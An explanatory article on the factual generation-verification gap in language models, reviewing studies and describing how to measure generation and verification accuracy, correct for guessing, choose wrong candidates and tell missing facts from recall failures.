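# How to narrow the factual generation-verification gap through training data, training order and evaluation

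## What the factual generation-verification gap is

Large language models answer factual questions using information stored in their parameters during training, and a user can test the same fact in two ways. In *generation*, the model must produce the answer, as in "What is the capital of France?" In *verification*, it judges whether a given answer is correct, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?" Any current model gets both of these right, but on less familiar facts accuracy often differs between the two tasks, and is usually higher for verification. The *factual generation-verification gap* (GV-gap) is verification accuracy minus generation accuracy on the same set of facts.

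Researchers often write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and answer, for example (France, capital, Paris). A generation question gives the subject and relation and asks for the answer, while a verification question also gives a candidate answer, such as Paris or Lyon, and asks whether it is correct. A fair verification test includes both correct and wrong candidates, because a model that accepted every candidate would get a perfect score if all of them were correct.

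The most direct study of the factual gap is a May 2026 paper by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre. They asked commercial models about stock index closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and correctly judged candidate answers 73% of the time, a gap of 28 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%, a gap of 18 points. Part of the gap exists because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores.

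The aim is to narrow the gap by improving generation. A gap near zero is not enough by itself, because a model that was not trained on a fact can neither produce it nor judge it better than chance, and a trainer could also close the gap by making verification worse.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues separate the factual gap from two others that go by the same name. The computational gap concerns problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Checking a finished Sudoku grid row by row is quick, but filling it in takes search. Most computer scientists believe that this asymmetry holds for a very large class of problems. The general question, known as P versus NP, is still open, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, a 2026 news report on a related problem. The aesthetic gap concerns taste. Many readers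 can tell a good short story from a poor one but could not write the good one, and no procedure settles whether they judged correctly.

Facts differ from both because nobody can derive, for example, the score of a 2013 basketball game from first principles. Extra reasoning may help a model retrieve a score it learned in training, but it cannot make up for a score missing from the training data.

Findings about one gap therefore do not carry over to another. *UQ* (2025), a project on assessing models with unsolved questions, compared answering with checking on 500 very hard exam questions. As models became more capable, their accuracy rose faster at checking answers than at giving them, so the gap widened. For simple facts, Davidson and colleagues found that the gap opens early in training and closes with enough *exposure*, the number of times a fact appears in training in any wording.

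*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found almost no factual generation-verification gap, largely because of how it defined the gap. The study tested whether a model can improve itself by filtering its own output. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model score them, and kept the ones with high scores. They defined the gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 17 points from a base of 9%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point.

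Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for the two abilities to converge. That may be right, but the 72B model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, so their explanation requires that it had barely learned most of the facts it missed. A simpler possible explanation, compatible with theirs, is that filtering can promote only an answer that the model has already sampled. If a model would recognise the right answer but never produces it, verification minus generation shows a gap that Song and colleagues' measure misses.

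### Why checking can be easier

A model generates an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

In generation, the model has to choose the right answer over every alternative, from the first token onwards. In verification, the prompt already contains an answer, and the model makes one yes-or-no decision on whether it is correct.

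Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give an example in which a model recognized a correct answer it had failed to generate, but also accepted a wrong one. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and in 1,000 samples it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, but it gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group".

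The advantage extended beyond buses. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). In every combination of model and relation, the probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of generating them. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to generate that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the information is in the model, but a user would not get the same accuracy from a prompt, because the classifier uses activations rather than the model's answers.

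Psychologists make a similar distinction between recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra as the answer as soon as they see it. According to the two-stage theory, recall requires searching memory and then deciding whether the result is right. Recognition requires only the decision, so it has one fewer step that can fail. However, Endel Tulving found that participants given the right cues could recall words they had just failed to recognise, so recognition is not always easier.

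Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) apply this vocabulary to models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. *Encoding* is the storage of a fact in the parameters, which shows when the model completes the fact in a context like its training text. *Recall* is producing an encoded fact in answer to a question worded differently. In one result that closely resembles the human pattern, models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source text named two things, but this disadvantage disappeared when they could choose the answer from a list. This similarity in behaviour does not establish that a language model runs a search followed by a decision, and Davidson and colleagues list a mechanistic account of the gap as still missing.

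Choosing from a list is also an easier test than yes-or-no verification, because the right answer only has to score higher than the other options. A model can rank Paris above Lyon and still accept both when a user asks about each separately.

Some failures to generate a correct answer have little to do with memory, so treating them as lost recall would target the wrong problem. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. The share of its answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 65% to 44%, while multiple-choice accuracy on a matched set of facts barely moved, so the measured gap widened. When they read 300 answers that had gone from right to wrong, they found that 77% had failed on format or wordiness. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the cases.

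### Tasks where generation runs ahead

On some tasks the asymmetry seems to be reversed. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarising, reading comprehension and common sense. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at writing an acceptable response but worse at picking the right response from a set. West and colleagues call this a paradox because in people understanding normally comes before generation.

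The Generative AI Paradox hypothesis compares models with humans. It holds that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will understand better by a clear margin. A model can satisfy that and still check more accurately than it generates, so the paradox is compatible with a positive GV-gap. The paper's results also depended heavily on how plausible the wrong candidates were, and that finding does carry over to facts. On a news-summary task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the alternatives were plainly off topic and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

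The gap can also reverse. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash drew an acceptable Minecraft build from its name in 80% of 100 cases but named the build in a picture in only 40%. Many different drawings of a castle are acceptable, which probably explains much of that result, whereas a factual question usually has one right answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents a different mismatch, in which seven models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly.

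### The stages of training

A model gets most of its factual knowledge from *pretraining* on a large and varied body of text. *Fine-tuning*, a part of post-training, then adapts the model on a much smaller and usually narrower dataset, for instance to answer questions or follow instructions. Many developers now add *mid-training* between the two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material with general pretraining data. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), developers also use this stage to adjust the learning rate and to lengthen the text a model can handle at once.

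Smaller models tend to have wider gaps. Within the Gemini 3 family, Davidson and colleagues measured a gap of 18 points for the largest model and 31 for the smallest. They attribute the widening to *distillation*, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. But these commercial models also differ in size, and the smallest differs in numerical precision, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference widened the gap.

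### The experiment of Davidson and colleagues

Real facts are poorly suited to studying how a gap arises. The open models in this experiment were pretrained on 4 to 36 trillion tokens, and outsiders can't count how often a given fact appeared in that data. A model may also guess a real answer from related knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Neither name was in the models' pretraining data, so exposure starts at zero and the experimenters control every increase. The odd names also make grading simple, since a model is very unlikely to write "Hoibalbali" by accident.

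Each fact appears in ten paraphrased sentences, 1,500 in all, and every sentence contains both the subject and the answer. The experimenters trained instruction-tuned models from four open families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), each at a size of 3 to 4 billion parameters and again at 11 to 14 billion. They tracked generation and verification through three phases:

- In **acquisition**, the model trains repeatedly on the invented facts. Verification improved before generation did.
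- In **continual learning**, it trains on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia, as any model does when its developers go on adding data. Generation of the invented facts suffered more than verification.
- In **updating**, it trains on new answers to facts it has already learned. Some models then accepted the old answer as well as the new one, a condition that Davidson and colleagues call the *multi-verse state*.

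To test verification, they asked both whether a candidate answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset a model's tendency to agree. They also checked for damage with control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting level, so the models had not begun to attach the new names to everything. However, rejecting an invented cure for malaria is easier than rejecting a different invented cure for an invented disease.

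The design has several limits. All the facts are single-hop, meaning that one stored association is enough to answer each question. The sentences are short and clean, whereas ordinary text often spreads a fact across a paragraph or leaves part of it implied. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that this makes their results a lower bound on what happens with natural data, but they did not test that. They also added the facts after pretraining, which they compare to mid-training. The comparison is loose because their models had already been through instruction tuning, and 1,500 sentences is tiny for a pretraining or mid-training dataset. Their tests of commercial models show similar patterns on real facts, but did not control the models' exposure to those facts.

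Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from how people curate data and train models, not from a basic limit of the architecture. They call for better data, curricula and evaluation, but did not test any of these as a remedy. They also did not test other mitigations, such as looking facts up in an external source or having a model choose among several of its own answers. The evidence on remedies comes from other experiments, most of which measured only generation. The gap narrows only if verification improves by less than generation, so a rise in generation alone can suggest a narrower gap but not confirm it.

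## Measure generation and verification separately

Measuring the gap takes three queries per fact. For (France, capital, Paris), they are:

- an open question, "What is the capital of France?"
- a verification query with the correct answer, "Is Paris the capital of France?"
- a verification query with a wrong candidate, "Is Lyon the capital of France?"

Each query should go to the model in a separate conversation, because a candidate in one could reveal the answer to another. The evaluator then calculates three rates over all the facts: how often the model produces the correct answer, how often it accepts the correct answer, and how often it rejects the wrong one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested commercial models this way on 100 stock index values, 50 basketball games and 40 lottery draws from each year. Training loss does not reveal the gap, so training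 logs cannot replace these tests.

### Utilities and the base rate

Davidson and colleagues call the two accuracies *utilities*. Generation utility is

$$U_G(m, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, r, y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[P_m(y = y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

Here *m* is the model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of facts. Each fact has a subject *x*, a relation *r* and a correct answer *y\**. $P_m$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all facts. In practice, $U_G$ is the share of open questions that the model answers correctly.

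Verification utility combines the other two rates, acceptance of correct answers (*A*) and rejection of wrong ones (*R*):

$$U_V = (1-\alpha_u)\,A + \alpha_u\,R, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\left[P_m(1 \mid x, r, y^*)\right], \quad R = \mathbb{E}\left[P_m(0 \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right]$$

A verdict of 1 means "correct" and 0 means "incorrect". $\tilde{y}$ is a wrong candidate for the same subject and relation, and the weight $\alpha_u$ is the probability that a user proposes a wrong candidate. So $U_V$ is the share of verdicts the model gets right when a fraction $\alpha_u$ of the candidates are wrong.

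A model can score well on this without knowing anything. If it calls every candidate correct, it is right whenever the candidate is, and scores $1-\alpha_u$. If it calls every candidate incorrect, it scores $\alpha_u$. The corrected utility subtracts whichever is larger:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha_u,\, 1-\alpha_u)$$

A verifier that labels every candidate "correct" has an accuracy of 0.9 when one candidate in ten is wrong, so a useful verifier has to exceed 0.9. When half are wrong, giving every candidate the same verdict yields only 0.5, so a useful verifier has to exceed only 0.5.

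The same model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Across all three datasets, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of correct answers and rejected 64% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are wrong, $U_V$ is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for giving every candidate the same verdict. If one in ten is wrong, $U_V$ is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.80, which is lower than the 0.90 for accepting every candidate. At these rates, the model scores higher than both always accepting and always rejecting only if between about 22% and 69% of the candidates are wrong. A verification score therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the share of wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues use one half, which makes $U_V$ the average of the acceptance and rejection rates.

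The gap is $U_V - U_G$, without the correction. In a balanced test, the corrected utility $U_V'$ cannot exceed 0.5, so subtracting $U_G$ from it would give even a model that knew every fact a gap of minus 50 points.

### A dispute over a basketball score

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. Davidson and colleagues use this case to show what a user gains from verification. On games from that period, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Asking it for the score is a coin flip. Asking it to judge both proposals has four possible outcomes:

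| | Rejects Bob's score (0.88) | Accepts Bob's score (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's score (0.80)** | Alice wins: 70.4% | Both accepted: 9.6% |
| **Rejects Alice's score (0.20)** | Neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

Each cell is the product of its row and column rates; for example, 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704. The model settles the dispute about 73% of the time, and it favors Alice in about 97% of those cases.

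The multiplication assumes that the two verdicts are independent. They may well not be, because a model with no memory of a game might tend to accept both scores or neither. Without the assumption, the same rates allow Alice to win from 68% to 80% of the time and Bob from 0% to 12%. An evaluator who has run both queries on the same games can count the four outcomes instead of multiplying.

Regardless of the assumption, Alice's lead over Bob is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, here 0.80 − 0.12, or 68 points.

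### How much of the gap is guessing

That lead is also an estimate of how many facts the model can verify without guessing. Suppose it knows a fraction *k* of them and guesses on the rest, with no regard to whether the candidate is right. In a balanced test it will be right on half of the guesses, so $U_V = k + (1-k)/2$ and

$$k = 2U_V - 1$$

which equals acceptance plus rejection minus one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, rescale their scores in the same way, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

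Comparing *k* with generation gives a gap corrected for guessing. The rates in the table come from Davidson and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. All figures are percentages or percentage points. Every row except the first is an average over the three datasets.

| Test | Generation | Accepts correct | Rejects wrong | Verification | Gap | Gap corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
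| GPT 5.4, 2013 games | 50 | 80 | 88 | 84 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 33 | −5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, more reasoning | 31 | 91 | 43 | 67 | 36 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 32 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, more reasoning | 35 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 28 | −9 |

On the averages, the gap almost disappears. GPT 5.4's falls from 28 points to 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 18 to 0. The smallest Gemini model's wider gap, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to distillation, disappears too. One would expect these averages if the models recognise about as many facts as they can produce and guess on the rest.

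For the 2013 games, by contrast, 18 of the 34 points remain after the correction. The averages probably obscure such cases because they combine stock index values, most of which the models can recall, with lottery numbers, most of which they can't. In the experiment with invented facts, verification was also well above chance while generation was still near zero, which guessing would not produce. So the gap is real for some facts, but the raw gap in a yes-or-no test overstates it, and evaluators should report the corrected figure alongside it. Differences of a point or two are not meaningful here because the published rates are rounded.

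### When the gap shrinks for the wrong reason

Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the table, from low to medium. Generation stayed at 35% and verification fell from 67% to 63%, so the gap narrowed from 32 points to 28. A developer who tracked only the gap would have recorded this as progress.

Verification accuracy averages the rate at which a model accepts correct statements and the rate at which it rejects incorrect ones, so it can hide changes when the two move in opposite directions. *Affirmation bias* is the first rate minus the second. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 Mini's verification accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, but its affirmation bias rose from 18 points to 49. It accepted many more correct answers but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, fewer than before. This change helps users who are usually right but harms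 those who are usually wrong. Flash Lite's bias fell from 22 points to zero, but mostly because the model accepted fewer correct answers.

Every report of the gap should include all three rates. A good result is a rise in the generation rate while the acceptance and rejection rates hold steady or improve.

### Open answers, multiple choice, and true or false

Many benchmarks already contain multiple-choice questions, which could be used for one side of the comparison. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how well different formats substitute for open answers. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and checked its open answers with a rule-based program. They then measured how closely each format's results agreed with those checks, question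 by question, using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Multiple choice reached only 0.26. Most of its errors gave the model credit for a problem it had failed to solve in the open format. Judging each option separately as true or false reached 0.43. *Answer matching*, in which a second model compares the open answer with a reference answer, reached 0.97 even when the second model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

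The model's accuracy was about 50% in the true-or-false format and about 52% with answer matching. Despite the similar totals, the two formats often differed on which problems the model got right, with an agreement of 0.43. A factual gap near zero could likewise hide some facts that the model can only verify and others that it can only generate. It is therefore worth keeping the results for each fact and counting the facts in each group.

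These were maths problems, so the sizes may not carry over to facts. Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 open answers on each of two sets of subject questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Answer matching again agreed most closely with the human grades, and the multiple-choice and true-or-false formats agreed least. The choice of format also changed which models ranked highest.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options and where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and options seem to give away the answer more often when a model writes them.

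A test of the gap should ask the open question without options and give one candidate answer in each verification query. Removing the options from an existing benchmark is not always enough, because many of its questions need them to show what kind of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for this reason. For example, "When did the war end?" needs to become "In which year did the war end?"

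### Choosing the wrong candidates

A model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France without knowing the capital. London is harder to reject, and Lyon is probably harder still. Since rejection makes up half of the verification score, an evaluator can widen or narrow the measured gap by changing which wrong answers the model is shown.

Davidson and colleagues made false candidates from the true answers by moving stock index values by up to 2%, changing basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and replacing two of the five main lottery numbers. These candidates are plausible but not equally hard to reject. Changing a close score by 10 points can make the wrong team win, and a model that remembers only the winner could then reject the false score. Partial knowledge of this kind may explain some of the verification advantage on basketball.

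The model's own mistakes are another source of hard candidates. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used the incorrect ones, such as "BMW" for the maker of the Volvo B58, because they thought randomly chosen names would be too easy to reject. The reference answer needs to be added if the samples don't include it, since otherwise the test can't show whether the model recognises it. On average, it was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and the researchers added it by hand.

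Candidates drawn from one model's mistakes are harder for that model than for others, so a comparison between models needs a shared set of candidates. A comparison before and after training needs the same candidates both times. The options-only test from the previous section is also worth repeating. If a small classifier can pick out the wrong candidates without seeing the questions, they are too easy to spot.

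### Asking whether an answer is incorrect

If a model answers "True" when asked whether Lyon is the capital of France, it may accept Lyon as the answer, or it may just be biased towards answering "True". Evaluators can distinguish the two by also asking whether Lyon is *incorrect*. A biased model will answer "True" again, while one that accepts Lyon will answer "False". Davidson and colleagues asked both questions in their experiment with invented facts and averaged the results.

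The second question introduces its own errors. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave six models a list of candidate answers and asked which were correct, then which were incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 picked 9 as the only correct answer and then listed it among the incorrect ones. On a scale from 0 (the two replies agree completely) to 100 (they do not agree at all), GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama-3-8B averaged 80.

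Negation seems to be part of the trouble. Models with high scores on this scale also tended to do badly on a separate negation test, with a correlation of 0.67, although this is based on only six models. Adding a sentence to explain "incorrect options" reduced GPT-4's inconsistency. The tasks were mathematical, but the difficulty is in the question's wording and could affect factual queries too. The prompts should define "True" and "False" in each version, and the evaluator should check the results for each version separately before averaging them. If a model does much worse on the negative version, the average understates what it can verify.

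### Control questions

Control questions, mentioned earlier, catch a model that has started to give the new answer everywhere. For each invented fact, Davidson and colleagues list eight queries:

- one open question about the fact
- two verification queries with the correct answer, one in each wording
- one open control question, such as what disease penicillin cures
- four verification control queries, which offer the invented answer to two real questions, in both wordings

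Both verification queries about the invented fact contain the correct answer, so a model that accepted every answer would pass them, and only the verification controls would reveal the problem. The open control tests only whether the model gives the invented name in answer to a different question. It doesn't test whether the model knows about penicillin, because any reply other than the invented name counts as correct. A trainer working with real facts should also add wrong candidate answers for the trained facts.

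### Grading the open answers

A program can grade the verification queries because they have only two possible answers. Open answers are harder to grade, and grading errors distort the measured gap. If the grader requires an exact string match, "NYC" counts as wrong when the reference is "New York City", which lowers measured generation accuracy and widens the gap. A change in format can account for most of an apparent loss of knowledge, as Chen and colleagues found with their medical model.

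String matching works well for invented names. Davidson and colleagues compared it with grading by a Gemini model and got similar accuracies for every model and epoch. Real names have aliases and different levels of detail, so a model judge works better if it sees the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues report that on the MATH problems, DeepSeek v3 reached an agreement of 0.98 when it saw the reference answer and 0.72 when it didn't. A judge without the reference is itself verifying, and has the same weaknesses as the model under test. On the subject questions, more than 80% of the strongest such judges' errors were wrong answers marked as right. These errors raise the generation score and make the gap look smaller than it is.

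Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because a model can score zero on generation either by always guessing wrong or by declining to guess. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model that Davidson and colleagues tested, had a generation accuracy of zero and declined to answer most open questions on the less widely covered topics. No model refused a verification query. The choice of scoring rule determines whether wrong guesses are penalised more heavily than refusals.

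### When the model checks its own answers

So far the candidates have come from the evaluator, who plays the part of a user. In the second way to define the gap, they come from the model itself. It answers the question and then judges its own answer. The share of wrong candidates is now the model's own error rate, $\alpha_m = 1 - U_G$, and Davidson and colleagues define the gap as

$$\Delta = U_{SV} - U_G$$

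where $U_{SV}$ is the share of its own answers that the model judges correctly. This measure also needs a correction for constant verdicts. A model that is right 20% of the time and calls all of its answers incorrect judges 80% of them correctly, which gives it a gap of 60 points without any ability to check.

Agreement between a model's generation and verification is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models endorsed their own answers, and noted that a model could agree with itself perfectly by always saying "correct". For trivia, they therefore had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then choose between the two when they were shown in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time. But a model with a firm false belief is also consistent. Mancoridis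 and Hitzig found that, among ten models, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Their study covered general concepts and deliberately excluded single facts, but the objection applies to facts too.

Song and colleagues measure how much accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. If a model gives every answer the same verdict, it favours none of them and the gap is zero, so the measure needs no further correction for constant verdicts. On the 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, none of the 21 models they tested gained as much as one point, and the largest loss was 2.3 points. They infer that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking then adds little.

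As noted earlier, one reason to doubt this is that filtering cannot promote an answer that the model never sampled. Gekhman and colleagues provide figures for other models and questions. Their models' single most likely answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing among 1,000 samples with a classifier trained on the models' activations raised accuracy to 24%, and adding the reference answer wherever it was missing from the samples raised it to 32%. No filter could have achieved about 8 of those 11 points of improvement, because they depended on answers that the models had not sampled.

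Missing answers cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the same experiment, a perfect checker would have reached 44% using only the sampled answers, so better checking could have helped a lot. The check Song and colleagues used on the trivia answers may have been too weak, because models had to reply "Correct" or "Incorrect" with no reasoning. On grade-school maths, the same kind of check lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's score by 5.6 points, while a check with written reasoning raised it by 1.8. They did not report a check with reasoning on the trivia questions.

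Davidson and colleagues reply that generation and verification had already converged for these well-covered facts. If so, the models should be unable to verify most of the answers they failed to produce.

One way to test this is to take the questions for which none of the 128 samples was correct and have the model judge the reference answer and a plausible wrong candidate. If the reply is right, the model should accept both about equally often. If it accepts the reference answer clearly more often, it can verify facts that it does not generate, and the filtering measure missed them. A second test would apply both measures after every epoch to the invented facts, for which exposure is known. If both gaps rise and then fall together, convergence is a good explanation for the result on Natural Questions. If the gap with supplied candidates opens while the filtering gap stays at zero, the disagreement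 comes from how the gap is defined. Neither paper reports either test.

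## Find out whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall

A model may get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but doesn't recall it in response to the question. Calderon and colleagues call the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two, so a trainer should find out which applies before choosing a remedy. A missing fact requires more or better exposure, because practice at recall can't supply a fact the model never learned. If the fact is stored, the model needs help recalling it, either from further training in how to answer or from reasoning before it answers.

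A model that reliably tells the right answer from plausible wrong ones when asked to verify them has probably stored something about the fact. But a correct yes-or-no reply about any single fact may be a lucky guess.

### Testing storage with the original text

Calderon and colleagues test storage by giving the model the text in which it probably met the fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money. Its ten questions are:

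- **Two encoding tasks.** The model sees the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name comes next. In one task it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.
- **Four recall questions without the article.** Two wordings of a *direct* question ask for the bassist. Two wordings of a *reverse* question name the bassist and ask for the band.
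- **Four multiple-choice questions**, one for each recall question.

Each model answered every question eight times. If *g(q)* is the share of correct answers to question *q*, leaving out replies that were vague or declined to answer, then the model passes when *g(q)* is above one half. The two definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

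where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two encoding tasks for the fact *f*, and $Q_f$ the four recall questions. So a model encodes a fact if it passes either encoding task, and knows it only if it passes all four recall questions.

The encoding tasks always run with thinking off, since a model that reasons might work out an answer it had not stored. The recall questions run both with and without thinking. Together the results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

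- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- **Recall failure:** it encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails the encoding tasks but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out or guessing.

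Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of them.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
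| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts in WikiProfile. They fail to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Most of their errors are failures to recall facts they encode.

Among small models, by contrast, Gemma 3 4B has about twice as many encoding failures as recall failures, and the 1B model stored hardly any of the facts. Larger Gemma models store much more, but recall failures also become more common, because a model can only fail to recall what it has stored. Someone training a model of a few billion parameters should therefore expect many facts to be missing.

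### How far to trust the profiles

The definitions make recall failures look common, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues chose these thresholds deliberately, reasoning that one success shows a fact is stored, whereas robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But a trainer may only care about one direction. GPT-5 passed all four recall questions on about 65% of the facts it encoded, and passed both direct questions, which follow the direction of the source text, on 83%. So about half of its recall failures disappear if users only ask in that direction.

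The encoding test may also be too easy to pass. A paragraph about a Scottish band narrows down the possible bassists, so some models may guess a name they never stored. To limit this, the researchers kept only answers they judged hard to guess from the preceding text. The strongest models also still showed near-complete encoding when the pass mark was raised from 50% to 99%.

The other limit is that the tested facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in pretraining. Even its least-read pages are prominent compared with, say, a company's internal documents, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence about such material.

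A trainer who added the facts can run a better version of the test, because they have the training text and don't have to guess where each fact appeared. They can cut off a training passage just before the answer and check whether the model completes it. Profiling one frontier model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, and dropping the multiple-choice questions or taking fewer samples would lower the cost.

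Without a source passage, an evaluator can instead give the model only the first token of the answer and see whether it produces the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes this test and compares the correct first token with wrong ones that are about equally likely and begin answers of the same type. This comparison is meant to separate recall from the effect of receiving any hint. The test requires an interface that lets the evaluator start the model's answer.

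### Rare facts and reverse questions

Rare facts can be harder to recall than popular ones even when a model has encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of about 21 points.

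This fits the experiment with invented facts, in which models needed more exposure to generate a fact than to verify it. It also means that the two kinds of remedy overlap, because if models store rare facts but struggle to recall them, more exposure may improve recall as well as storage. However, page views are only a rough proxy for exposure, and popular facts may differ from rare ones in other ways.

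For encoded facts, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-5, for example, passed 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well. This suggests that the problem is recall, because reverse questions should have been harder in both formats if the models had stored the association in one direction only.

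This is the closest WikiProfile comes to measuring the generation-verification gap, because it tests generation and recognition on the same facts. Its multiple-choice format is easier than yes-or-no verification, but the results still suggest that the gap is wider for reverse questions, because models are worse at generating the answers but no worse at recognizing them.

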